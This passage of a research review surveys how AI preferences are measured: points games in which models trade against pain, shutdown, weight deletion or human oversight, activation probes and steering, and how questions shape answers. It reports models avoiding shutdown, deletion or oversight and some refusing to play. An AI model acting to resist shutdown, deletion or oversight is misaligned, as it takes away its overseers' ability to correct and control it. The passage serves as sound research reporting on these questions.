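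Four of the nine models made a trade-off in at least one version. Only Cohere's Command R+ did so for both pain and pleasure on both kinds of scale. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at every level and almost always took points over pleasure. Claude 3 Opus often refused to play when the prompt described the sensation as intense, and in one refusal it treated the game as encouraging self-harm. Keeling and colleagues suggest that safety training may mask a more graded response in models like these. Command R+ gave up points to avoid "extremely intense" pain but took them when the pain was "excruciating", which suggests it may have misunderstood the top of the scale.

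The pain in this game is only described in the prompt, so the choices are closer to stated preferences than to revealed ones. Keeling and colleagues accept that a model could use its knowledge of how pain motivates people to imitate a person, without being motivated itself. They do not treat trade-offs as a test of sentience.

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) kept the game but replaced pain with events that might matter to an AI system. In five versions, choosing 3 brought either a period of shutdown, reduced computing power, restricted capabilities or human oversight, or a chance that someone would delete the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network). A sixth version offered free time for choosing 2. The researchers tested eight models at 11 levels of intensity, with 50 runs at each level. They sorted the 48 combinations of model and version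 into four tiers by the size, statistical significance and smoothness of the change in behaviour.

| Tier | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive (large and gradual change) | 1 | 2.1% |
| Threshold (orderly change, often a sharp switch) | 4 | 8.3% |
| Weak | 17 | 35.4% |
| No trade-off | 26 | 54.2% |

Mikaelson and colleagues count the top two tiers, or 10.4% of the combinations, as showing meaningful preference coherence. Three of the four threshold cases concerned deletion. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the third point at any chance of deletion, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it up only when the chance reached 50%. The researchers conclude that current systems lack unified preferences and may be poorly prepared for work that involves complex trade-offs between values.

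In 14 of the 26 combinations with no trade-off, the model's pattern of choices was identical at all 11 levels. A model that always takes three points after being told to maximise points is behaving consistently. It may prefer the points to anything else on offer, or it may just be following the instruction. Only a model that avoided the three-point option even at level zero, where that option had no downside, would be reacting to the words and not to the trade-off.

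A small amount of noise can also push a preference into a lower tier. To count as orderly, a model's choices had to move in one direction across all 11 levels. With 50 runs per level, chance can shift an observed rate by seven percentage points or more when the true rate is near 50%, so an orderly preference can easily show a small reversal. Claude Sonnet 4.5's response to capability restrictions fell in the weak tier even though its rate of choosing one option ranged from 0% to 100%. The researchers acknowledge that their cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary.

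The only adaptive case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to capability restrictions, has a different problem. The prompt for that category describes a scale from no shutdown to the longest shutdown imaginable, so it isn't clear whether the model was responding to the threat of restrictions or of shutdown.

A model might also avoid shutdown only because it expects to earn more points in later rounds. To test this, the researchers added "This is the FINAL round of the game" to the prompts and ran each level ten times, a fifth as many runs as before. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices barely changed, which is evidence against the explanation. GPT-4o became less averse to losing computing power, which fits the explanation, but more averse to oversight, which does not. GPT-5's response to capability restrictions was no longer statistically significant, which the researchers read as partial support. But the slope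 moved only from −0.20 to −0.16, and a weak effect is harder to detect with fewer runs.

Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they could not carry out the threats or grant the free time. A model that ignores a threat of deletion may be indifferent to deletion, or it may not believe the threat.

### Rooms, letters and coins

Tagliabue and Dung combined a hypothetical price with a real activity. They asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about and used the answers to choose topics for each model. They placed each model in a virtual building with four rooms of letters. One room held letters on the model's favourite topics, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. After touring all four rooms, the model could move around and read what it liked, and it automatically replied to every letter it read.

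In one condition the model explored freely. In another, after four letters, the researchers gave it 200 coins and began to charge for entry. The favourite room cost 20 coins, the coding and repetitive rooms 10 each, and the criticism room 2. In a third, the researchers paid the model to enter rooms, most for the criticism room and least for its favourite. A model that keeps returning to its favourite room despite these prices shows a stronger preference than one that visits when entry is free.

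Over 90 sessions, the correlation between the models' stated interests and their behaviour was clearer for some models and conditions than for others. Tagliabue and Dung reason that if several independent measures agree, they are probably measuring the same thing. But the same model, usually in the role of the Assistant, produced both the stated interests and the movements, so these measures are not fully independent. A model could play a consistent character in both without the stated interest itself driving its movements. The agreement is still useful for prediction, because the models' stated interests were some guide to how they then spent their time. Their answers to the wellbeing questionnaire were less stable and changed with small alterations to the prompt.

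### Inferring preferences from decisions

Someone who walks past a vegetarian café to reach a doughnut shop may prefer doughnuts or may wrongly believe that the café is closed, and we can't tell which from the walk alone. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) presented a method for inferring preferences, false beliefs and inconsistency over time together from sequences of actions.

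The problem is sharper when errors have different costs. Suppose a model must decide whether a patient has a disease, and believes that the probability is p. Let c_FP be the cost of a false positive, which means diagnosing a healthy patient, and c_FN the cost of a false negative, which means missing a sick one. The expected cost of diagnosing the disease is (1 − p)c_FP, and the expected cost of ruling it out is p·c_FN. Diagnosis is therefore the better choice when

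c_FN / c_FP > (1 − p) / p

If the model makes the diagnosis and gives it a 60% chance of being correct, it may weigh the two errors equally. If it gives the diagnosis a 20% chance, it must weigh a missed case more than four times as heavily as a false alarm. The same decision fits both weightings, so a researcher has to know what probability the model assigns before inferring how it weighs the errors.

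In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore measured beliefs and decisions separately. They used stylised medical cases involving heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and crying infants. In one conversation they asked the model for the probability that the patient had the condition. In another they gave it the same evidence and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. They call the preferences "revealed" because they infer them from the model's decisions, although those decisions affected no real patients.

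Deferring has its own cost, c_D. With invented costs of 1 for a false positive, 4 for a false negative and 0.5 for deferring, the best policy is to rule the disease out when p is below 12.5%, diagnose it when p is above 50%, and defer in between. Real decisions are noisier than this, so the researchers used a formula that extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options:

P(action) = e^−L(action) / Σ e^−L(any action)

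L is the expected loss from an action, and the sum runs over all three actions. A computer finds the losses that make the observed decisions most likely. Only the ratios between the losses are meaningful, because multiplying all the losses and the amount of noise by the same number leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The researchers then checked how often the model's decisions matched the best action implied by its beliefs and costs. They did this once with the costs they had fitted to its decisions and once with the costs it reported when asked directly.

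| Model | Reported costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, true probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 98.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 90.6% |

Reported costs were a poor guide to what the models did. All of the models tended to exaggerate how much worse they treated a missed case than a false alarm. The comparison somewhat favours the fitted costs, because they are scored on the same decisions they were fitted to. Some of the agreement is also easy to achieve, because in some settings the models almost always deferred. A very low cost of deferring fits that behaviour but reveals little about how a model weighs the two kinds of error. Even so, these problems can't easily explain a gap as large as the one for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

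Yamin and colleagues also tried to change the models' preferences by stating the costs in the prompt. The costs implied by the models' decisions usually moved in the requested direction, but often fell short or overshot, and sometimes moved the wrong way. The researchers predicted how much each model's decisions would improve if it adopted the stated costs exactly. These predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvements, which rose to 0.91 when they used costs re-estimated from the new decisions. Because that re-estimate requires seeing the new decisions first, the higher correlation is weaker evidence that the improvements could have been predicted.

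Stating the true probability in the prompt unexpectedly made the models more decisive, as if they had become more averse to deferring. If a model's beliefs and preferences were separate, this information would correct the belief and leave the preferences unchanged. Predictions based on that assumption had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements. The models' apparent reluctance to commit therefore depended partly on whether the prompt put a number on the uncertainty.

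The method also relies on the model reporting the probability it actually uses to decide. Yamin and colleagues found that random errors of about 10% in the reported beliefs changed the median cost ratios by at most 2.5%. A systematic error would be more serious. If a model reports 20% but decides as though the probability were 40%, the fitted costs will overstate how much it wants to avoid missed cases.

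*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) treats the model's belief as a hidden quantity to infer from its actions. This requires restricting how beliefs can lead to actions, because otherwise almost any behaviour would fit some belief. One restriction is that the belief must contain all the information about the outcome that the model uses in its decisions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach to repeated games in which a model decides how much to contribute alongside a partner. It estimates the model's preferences together with features of its decision-making, such as how heavily it discounts later rounds, so the preference estimates reflect uncertainty about both.

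The most direct check on any such method is to apply it to a model whose preferences are already known. Buchanan and Foster trained an open-source model towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, then estimated those levels from its choices on menus of investments it had not seen in training. Their method recovered both levels with high precision. A comparable check for medical decisions would need a model with known beliefs as well as known costs.

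## Can a preference be read from a model's internal activations?

A model's answer is the last step of a long computation, and researchers with access to the network can examine the earlier steps. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for that token, called activations. Google's open-weight model Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers and produces 5,376 activations per token at each layer. The activations at a token depend on that token and the text before it, so those at the end of a request can carry information about the whole request.

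A linear probe gives each activation a weight and adds up the results:

û = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and û is the probe's estimate. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and û rises as x moves in that direction. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) notes that researchers have used linear probes to read grammar, facts, sentiment and truthfulness from language models.

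A probe can predict a model's choices without detecting its preferences. For example, if a model prefers maths problems, a probe that only detects whether a task is a maths problem will predict many of its choices. An early write-up of Oscar Gilg's project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, therefore distinguishes descriptive representations, such as "this is a maths problem", from evaluative ones, which encode how strongly the model prefers something and help to cause its choices. An evaluative representation should predict the model's choices and change when its preferences change, and altering the representation should alter those choices. A descriptive representation of maths problems would stay the same even if the model's preference for maths reversed.

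### Predicting choices

Gilg and colleagues ran all three tests in a preprint posted in May 2026 and since revised. They drew 6,000 tasks from five public collections, including real requests to ChatGPT, competition maths and harmful requests. They had the model choose between pairs of tasks and fitted Thurstonian utilities to its choices, much as Mazeika and colleagues had done for outcomes.

They then showed the model each task on its own and recorded its activations. For Gemma, they took the activations at the end-of-turn token, which closes the user's message. For the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, they took them at the last token before the reply. Because the probe's input comes from a single task, it cannot use the order of the options or the wording of the choice.

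With 5,376 weights and only 4,000 training tasks, an ordinary regression could fit the training scores perfectly and still predict new ones badly. The researchers used ridge regression, which penalises large weights. It finds the w and b that minimise

Σᵢ (uᵢ − w · xᵢ − b)² + α Σⱼ wⱼ²

where uᵢ is the utility of task i and α sets the strength of the penalty. They chose α by its performance on another 1,000 tasks.

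On held-out tasks, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.867 with the fitted utilities for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. The researchers also sorted the tasks into 14 topics and, for each topic, trained a probe on the other 13 and tested it on the one left out. The correlations fell only to 0.834 for Gemma and 0.872 for Qwen. A probe that had only learned which topics a model likes could not do this, because that knowledge doesn't help rank tasks within a new topic.

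Broader features, such as how harmful or open-ended a request is, would still carry over between topics. To estimate how much these features explain, the researchers trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate network that turns text into a list of numbers representing its content. The encoder played no part in the model's choices, so whatever this probe predicts could come from the content of the tasks alone.

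This comparison depends on the quality of the encoder. The earlier write-up used one with 22 million parameters, which reached a correlation of 0.35 on left-out topics, compared with 0.82 for Gemma. A reader objected that such a small encoder was not a fair baseline. Gilg agreed and tried one with 8 billion parameters, which came close to the 0.63 he had obtained from the version of Gemma before post-training. The current preprint uses the larger encoder, and the probe still beats it for both models, by a wider margin on left-out topics.

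That is evidence that the activations contain more than a description of the task, but Gilg himself suggested another explanation, that post-training may simply teach a model to gather a better description at the end of the user's message. The same reader proposed a stricter test, checking whether a model's own activations predict its preferences better than another model's activations do. Gilg said he would try this with sufficiently different models, because comparisons between models with similar preferences are hard to interpret.

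Successful decoding is also fairly common. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes work by Ren and colleagues in which twelve open-weight models had to say which of two conversations made them happier. Probes predicted these answers with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for utilities fitted directly to the answers. A high correlation alone is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found an evaluative representation.

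### When the preference changes

Researchers can keep a task the same and use a prompt to change how much the model likes it. In one of Gilg and colleagues' experiments, the prompt said that the model loved cheese but found maths tedious, and the task was a maths problem about cheese. The prompt didn't specify which preference should take priority. Across 48 such conditions, the change in a task's probe score correlated at 0.88 with the change in how often the model chose it.

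Another experiment used pairs of ten-sentence biographies that differed only in one sentence, which said the character was either fascinated by a subject or disliked it. Among 50 tasks, the one on that subject had the largest difference in probe score between the two versions in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. Both versions named the subject, so a probe that only detected a match between the biography and the task should not have produced this result.

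The most striking change came from a persona called Damien Kross, whom the prompt describes as cruel for its own sake and disgusted by constructive work. Gilg and colleagues compared probe scores for about 500 harmful prompts and their benign rewrites. When Gemma played the Assistant, the harmful prompts scored 4.52 lower than the benign ones. When it played Damien Kross, they scored 1.15 higher, even though the researchers used the same probe, which they had trained only on the Assistant. The text encoder did not reproduce this reversal.

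Gemma's scores for true and false statements showed a similar pattern. True statements scored 1.9 standard deviations higher than false ones under the Assistant persona, but 1.84 lower when the prompt described a compulsive liar.

The reversal for harm appeared only in Gemma, and only when the researchers took the reading at the end of a reply they had supplied. At the end of the user's message in Gemma, and at both points in Qwen, the gap shrank towards zero without changing sign. A smaller gap is weaker evidence of a changed preference than a reversal is, because an unfamiliar prompt might blur the probe's readings without altering any preference. At the end of the user's message, the text encoder was better than the probe at telling harmful prompts from benign ones.

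### Changing the activations

A representation can follow a model's preferences without influencing them, as a thermometer follows the temperature of a room. To test for influence, researchers add the probe's direction to the activations while the model is running, a technique called steering:

h ← h + c N ŵ

Here h is the list of activations at a token, ŵ is the probe's direction scaled to length one, N is the average length of the activations at that layer, and c is the steering strength. Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma two tasks, then added the direction at the tokens of one and subtracted it at the tokens of the other, at layer 23 and with c no larger than 0.06. Reversing the sign of the steering changed the probability that Gemma picked a given task by about 94 percentage points. When they steered only one of the two tasks, reversing the sign changed the probability by about 50 points.

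In the earlier write-up, steering shifted choices by only about 17 points, even on pairs where the model had no firm favourite. Much of the improvement since then probably comes from steering at a better layer. The earlier experiment used the probe from layer 31, and a later sweep found that steering works best between layers 17 and 26. Random directions had almost no average effect in the earlier experiment, so arbitrary disturbance of the network doesn't explain the result.

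The researchers describe the range of strengths they report as exploratory. They chose layer 23 after trying 50 pairs, and settled on the maximum strength after seeing the results for the main set of 150. Some tasks appeared in both sets. This could somewhat exaggerate the effect, but is unlikely to explain a swing of 94 points.

When Gilg and colleagues added the direction to the words of a benign task, the model picked that task even with the evil persona. This is evidence against the  explanation that the direction only makes the model follow its prompt more closely, which should push the evil persona towards harmful tasks whichever task they steered. They accept that they have not excluded every explanation based on salience. Adding the direction to a task's words might make the task more prominent to the model without making it more attractive.

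The same method failed on Qwen. In a pilot with ten pairs, steering at the best layer produced a swing of 6 points, and much stronger steering produced swings of 5 to 17 points with no clear trend. Yet at the layers the researchers compared, the probe predicted Qwen's utilities better than Gemma's (0.946 against 0.874). The researchers suggest that steering may have failed because Qwen sends each token through only a few of its many specialised sub-networks. An accurate probe therefore doesn't guarantee control over a model's choices, and the causal evidence comes from only one model.

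Even in Gemma, the direction is not essential. Removing it from the activations changed only 1–2% of the model's choices, while removing a random direction changed between about 4% and 25%. The researchers conclude that the choice probably depends on many directions. They add that removing a single direction may be too small a disturbance to matter, though this is hard to reconcile with the larger effect of removing random ones.

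The researchers also looked for the point at which Gemma settles on an answer. They ran each pair of tasks in both orders, then copied the activations at the end-of-turn token from one run into the other. This reversed the model's choice in 57% of cases. In a follow-up with 200 prompts, the rate was 84%, and it fell to 31% when the receiving prompt contained two unrelated tasks. The activations at this token therefore seem to encode partly a position, such as "the task in slot B", and partly the particular task. The probe avoids this positional signal because it was trained on activations from single tasks.

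### Different characters, partly shared machinery

The evil persona's reversal raises the question of whether the network represents each character's preferences separately or in a way common to all of them. Gilg and colleagues compared the Assistant with six prompted personas: the evil one, a mathematician, a strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, and Aura, an AI that believes it has subjective experience. They had tried fifteen prompts and kept a varied set, because transfer between near-identical characters would be weak evidence of a common representation.

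The test trains a probe on the Assistant, applies it to the activations Gemma produces while playing another character, and compares the estimates with that character's own utilities. If the probe could only track the Assistant's preferences, its estimates would correlate with the other character's utilities no better than the Assistant's utilities do. For the evil persona, the Assistant's utilities have a correlation of −0.146 with the persona's, while the probe's estimates have a correlation of 0.243.

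This is an improvement because the correlation is now positive, but at 0.243 it accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. Transfer between other personas was usually better. Across all 42 pairs of different training and test personas, the average correlation was about 0.44, and the probe always beat the baseline. With the same total of 2,000 training tasks, training on four personas instead of one raised the average correlation with a new persona's utilities from 0.49 to 0.71.

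When the researchers trained a probe on one non-Assistant persona and tested it while Gemma played another, the probe's estimates still matched the first persona's utilities more closely (an average correlation of 0.67) than the second's (0.43).

Some people have suggested that a model has one fixed set of preferences, perhaps the Assistant's, beneath every role it plays. If so, errors in the estimated preferences should lean towards the Assistant's preferences, whichever characters are involved. After allowing for the personas used in training and testing, the researchers found that the estimates resembled the mathematician's utilities slightly more than the Assistant's, with Aura's and the strategist's close behind. They found no clear sign of an underlying preference shared by all the personas. The characters do seem to share some of the machinery for ranking tasks, but it produces different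 rankings for different characters.

That conclusion applies mainly to characters created by prompts. The evidence conflicts for characters trained into the network's weights. The researchers took eleven versions of the small model Llama-3.1-8B that others had trained to have traits such as sarcasm or remorse. A probe trained on the ordinary Assistant beat the baseline for all eleven, although the researchers picked the best layer for each character, which biases the result upward. They then trained Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist. Predictions from the Assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and predictions from the sadist's probe had a correlation of 0.05 with the Assistant's utilities. This failure matters for using probes to find misaligned models, because unwanted goals could also come from training.

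A sceptic could still say that these probes detect the network's knowledge of what a character would like, without the network itself liking anything. Williams makes the related argument that existing experiments on models don't adequately separate states that function like pleasure and pain from preferences, value judgements or role-play.

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) shows how hard it is to distinguish a model's own preference from its judgment of what anyone would prefer. While models processed text about one of two meaningless "zones", the researchers steered their activations along a direction derived from passages about good and bad moods. They then turned the steering off and asked the models which zone they would choose. In five of seven open-weight models, positive steering reliably made the model more likely to choose the zone it was paired with,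 even when the visible text was identical in every condition. But it had just as much effect on the models' predictions about a person who had never visited either zone. The steering seems to have made the models treat the zone as better for anyone, without leaving a record of how they themselves had fared there.

The objection is weaker against a claim about preferences in the behavioural sense. If a representation of what the current character would like determines what the model picks, it functions as a preference. Gilg and colleagues do not claim that their results show any capacity for feeling. The results of the two studies also do not fully match. Gilg and colleagues could steer Gemma-3-27B, but it is one of the two models in which Berg and Kaiser found no robust effect.

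### Being on the right track

Some internal signals of "good" or "bad" are not preferences. In *The Value Axis*, a June 2026 preprint, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey looked for a signal of whether a model's current approach is likely to succeed. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, a small model, and used 300 synthetic conversations about a game in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and learns only whether each attempt passed. In the first paragraph after the player had worked out the rule, they subtracted the average activations before the dash from the average activations after it. They then averaged this difference over all the conversations to get the value axis.

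A new passage's score measures how closely its activations point along the axis. Correct code tended to score higher than corrupted code. On competition maths problems, the score dropped when the model began to correct itself. Steering towards high value made the model more often say that its answer would be right and less likely to backtrack, and steering the other way had the opposite effect.

Jiang and colleagues then trained 50 copies of the model to pick a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a list. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Training raised the rate at which the copies picked the word from 27% to 88%. When the word appeared in the model's own answer, it had the highest value of all the options in 21% of trials before training and 36.2% after. When it appeared in the user's list of options, ten of the copies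 showed almost no change (19.3% to 20.2%), and steering the word's activations there along the value axis did not make the untrained model choose it more often.

A preference should show up before the model has chosen, but the value axis seems to track the model's confidence once it has begun to act. The researchers found another direction that behaves more like a preference by comparing the paragraph after the player's first positive feedback with the paragraph that prompted it. Steering an option along this "boundary axis" increased how often the model chose it from 37.7% to 44.1%.

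A model may well be most confident about work it would not choose. Among real user prompts, requests to extract figures from a text and return them in a fixed format had the highest values, while a request for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake* had one of the lowest. Yet Gemma strongly preferred fiction in Gilg's tests, and the more capable reasoning models in Wang and colleagues' study avoided long, tedious jobs. These are different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

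Training does connect the preferred word to the effects of steering towards high value. When Jiang and colleagues told the trained copies to use their preferred word in function and variable names, the copies wrote shorter code with fewer comments, as the original model did under steering. The researchers suggest that the axis could help measure a model's goals without relying on its self-reports. They also warn that a direction built from one artificial game may contain quirks of that game.

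### What a probe inherits

A probe learns from utilities that researchers fitted to a model's choices, so it repeats any systematic error in those choices. If a model picks tasks because their phrasing is familiar, the probe will learn to detect familiar phrasing. In the earlier write-up, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B refused about 35% of harmful requests. Gilg thinks the refusals distorted the utilities of those requests, and his probe did worse on safety topics when its training data included them. The probe also depends on the mix of tasks. When Gilg and colleagues left out the collection of everyday instructions and repeated the fit, the new utilities correlated at 0.93 with the old ones, but the similarity between the old and new probe directions was only 0.71, where 1 would mean identical.

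The method also requires access to the network's activations. Outside researchers can apply it to open-weight models such as Gemma, but only the developer can apply it to most leading commercial models. Anthropic, for instance, has studied representations of emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Evaluators with access to a model's activations can use a probe to score a task without asking the model to choose, which avoids some of the problems of forced-choice questions. But to interpret the score, they need to know which role the model is playing. In Gemma, a low score for a harmful request means the current character is averse to it, and the same request can score high under a different prompt. A probe tested only on the Assistant role can therefore mislead evaluators when a user, a long conversation or further training has moved the model into another role.

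## How much of a measured preference comes from the way the question is asked?

A model's answer to a preference question depends on the question as well as the model, and a study that uses only one format can't separate the two influences. In March 2025, Khan and colleagues had five leading models of the time judge pairs of cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as more individualist or more collectivist, along six dimensions. Telling the models to explain their reasoning before rating the letters significantly changed the ratings on three of the six dimensions. Casting the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach also changed the ratings on three. In a separate test with survey questions, the researchers reversed the order of the answer options or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference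 between people in different countries.

The researchers do not conclude that such measurements are worthless, and they accept that preferences may be stable in some circumstances. Later preprints have tested how much the results depend on the measurement method, the task surrounding the question, the wording of the options, and whether the model may decline to choose.

### Changing the instrument

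Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences were largely coherent, while Mikaelson and colleagues found that most were not. The two studies used different models, outcomes and instruments, so any of these could explain the disagreement. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, kept the models and outcomes fixed and varied only the instrument. The 15 outcomes might all matter to an AI system's welfare, and include shutdown, human oversight, repetitive work and memory between conversations. Hung put them to eight models, five times each, through five instruments:

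- a forced choice between two outcomes, in Mazeika and colleagues' wording
- Mikaelson and colleagues' points game, with the size of the cost given in numbers
- the same kind of game with the cost described in words, as in Keeling and colleagues' study
- a direct question about how much of one outcome is worth how much of another
- a question asking the model to predict which of two outcomes it would choose.

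All five measure stated preferences, because the outcomes were hypothetical. Hung also designed a behavioural task but did not build it, so the results don't apply directly to experiments in which a model must do the work it picks.

The instruments produce scores in different units, so Hung standardised each model's scores on each instrument. This leaves only the model's relative preferences among the 15 outcomes. Hung then applied generalisability theory, which psychologists developed to judge how well a test score would generalise to other testing conditions. It treats each score as one of many measurements that a researcher could have made, and divides the variance in the scores among its sources.

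| Source of variance | Variance | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.1883 | Preferences common to all the models and instruments |
| Instrument × outcome | 0.3124 | Changes that an instrument causes in every model |
| Model × outcome | 0.0279 | A model's distinctive preferences that persist across instruments |
| Model × instrument × outcome | 0.1963 | A model's distinctive preferences that appear only with some instruments |
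| Residual | 0.3279 | Differences between repeats of the same measurement |

Suppose one model accepts human oversight more readily than the others do. If it does so with all five instruments, the difference adds to the model × outcome variance. If it does so only in the forced choice, the difference adds to the three-way interaction. Hung's main result is the interaction's share of these two components:

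0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 87.6%

Most of the difference between models' preferences therefore changed with the instrument. Estimation error alone would make this share greater than zero, so Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which the instrument had no effect. The share averaged 27.8% in these simulations and never exceeded 44.2%.

The same components show how reliably a study would measure a model's distinctive preferences. With n instruments and r repeats, the generalisability coefficient is

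G = V(model × outcome) / [V(model × outcome) + V(three-way)/n + V(residual)/(n·r)]

where V is the variance from each source. A coefficient of 1 would mean that a new set of instruments would reproduce the differences between models perfectly. With five instruments and five repeats,

G = 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.03926 + 0.01312) = 0.348

Psychologists usually require a coefficient (G) of at least 0.80 before they use a test to make decisions about an individual. Both error terms are inversely proportional to the number of instruments, so the ratio G/(1 − G) is proportional to it. Five instruments give a ratio of 0.348/0.652 = 0.534, or about 0.1067 per instrument. A coefficient of 0.80 requires a ratio of 4, and 4/0.1067 is about 37.5, so a study would need 38 instruments. Repeating the same questions ten times instead of five would raise the coefficient only to 0.378, while using ten instruments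 instead of five would raise it to 0.516.

The figure of 38 depends on new instruments resembling a random draw from the population that produced these five. But the five are not very independent. Averaged over the models, scores from the forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99, and scores from the two points games correlated at 0.86. The forced choice correlated at 0.01 with the numerical points game and at −0.29 with the verbal one. Hung had to write part of the verbal game's wording and acknowledges that an error there could explain the negative value.

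The best reply to Hung is that these methods may measure different dispositions. In a forced choice, the model picks between two outcomes, while the points game tests whether it will disobey an instruction to maximise its points. A model could consistently choose other outcomes over shutdown and still follow that instruction. Both methods could then be valid, and averaging their results would hide the difference.

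The 87.6% concerns only what distinguishes the models, so it isn't the share of all preferences that comes from the instrument. The five models in the main analysis had similar preferences, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.95, and a developer who wants to know what its own model prefers is also interested in the preferences it shares with other models. Hung doesn't report an estimate that includes these shared preferences, but Hung's figures allow a rough one. Adding the outcome variance to the numerator and denominator, and the instrument × outcome variance to the error, gives a coefficient of about 0.65 with five instruments. About 11 instruments would reach 0.80. A single instrument with five repeats would reach only 0.27, so dependence on the instrument is a smaller problem by this estimate, but still a serious one.

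Reliability also varied greatly between outcomes. With five instruments, the coefficient was 0.894 for human oversight and 0.769 for criticism, but zero for the deletion of a model's weights, reduced computing power, leaving a distressing conversation and memory between conversations. A coefficient of zero means that the instruments could not reliably distinguish one model from another. The models were not necessarily indifferent to these outcomes, since five models with the same preference would also produce a zero.

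The study is a preprint by one author from a short research sprint, and its main analysis omits three of the eight models because too many of their answers could not be scored. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4% of the scored questions and answered zero to every scorable exchange-rate question. Hermes 3 often exceeded the reply length limit, and Llama 3.1 70B sometimes gave answers in the wrong format. The estimate of 38 instruments depends heavily on the model × outcome variance, which is small and comes from only five models. If the true variance were twice as large, 19 instruments would be enough. The broader finding held up better, with the interaction's share staying between 77.7% and 93.4% when Hung removed any one instrument, any one model, or four outcomes that didn't fit the verbal scale.

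### Changing the task around the question

All of Hung's questions stood alone, whereas most users ask a model to make choices as part of a larger task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, call this task the deployment context. They asked five models the same questions as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a video blog, and also with no task. They named the task in one line before the question and, in another line after it, told the model to reason within that context. The model could write up to 768 tokens before choosing, but the main patterns also appeared when it had to answer immediately.

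In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six questions, such as which has better "vibes" or a higher life expectancy. Comparing every pair of contexts on each question showed that Llama-3.3-70B's choices differed significantly in 22 of 60 cases (37%). Paraphrasing the question made a significant difference in 3 of 30 cases (10%), and changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150 (5%). Mazeika and colleagues had found that their results survived rewording, translation into seven languages and the addition of unrelated text. This is good evidence that the scores aren't an accident of phrasing, but it doesn't cover surrounding text that changes the model's task.

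The second experiment used 50 outcomes, many similar to those of Mazeika and colleagues. The researchers fitted a separate set of Thurstonian utilities for each context. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, yet 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Exchange rates between outcomes differed by a median factor of 2.47.

These results are compatible because a rank correlation over a long and varied list is insensitive to local changes. Spearman's rank correlation is

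ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of outcomes and d is the change in an outcome's rank. The list included 14 outcomes about saving lives or adding years of life in different regions of the world. Suppose that these occupy 14 neighbouring places, and that a new context exactly reverses their order while leaving the other 36 outcomes alone. Then Σd² is 910 and ρ is still 0.956. The model would have reversed all its priorities between regions, but the overall correlation would hardly show it.

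Exchange rates can change even when no outcome changes rank. Here is an invented example:

| Outcome | Utility with no task | Utility in a Reddit post |
|---|---|---|
| Curing a disease | 4 | 4 |
| Saving a life | 2 | 3 |
| Receiving money | 1 | 0.6 |
| No change | 0 | 0 |
| Nuclear war | −4 | −4 |

The rankings are identical, so their correlation is 1. But saving a life is worth twice as much as the money in one context and five times as much in the other, a change by a factor of 2.5.

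Trhlik and colleagues calculated their exchange rates in this way, as ratios of utilities measured from "no change". For each pair of outcomes, they divided the largest of five ratios by the smallest. The factor of 2.47 is the average of the five models' medians, which ranged from 1.69 for Llama-3.1-8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sampling error alone would push this factor above 1, and comparing only two contexts at a time gives a typical factor of 1.55. Mazeika and colleagues' rates instead compare quantities of two goods, so the factor of 2.47 doesn't translate directly into numbers of lives.

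The researchers say that the instability is concentrated in human life and self-preservation, the two areas behind the most alarming conclusions of earlier work. The evidence is stronger for human life. When they ranked only the outcomes in that category, the correlation between the two least similar contexts averaged 0.71 across models and was as low as 0.42 for Qwen3-30B. For self-preservation, the correlation was 0.40 for Mistral Small 4 and 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the other three models kept the same order in every context. However, outcomes about animals moved further in the overall ranking than outcomes in either category. Exchange rates against $1 million also varied more for world events (by a factor of 2.73) than for human lives (1.84).

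Even so, changing the context can alter a conclusion that matters for safety. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing "AI self-modification" above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

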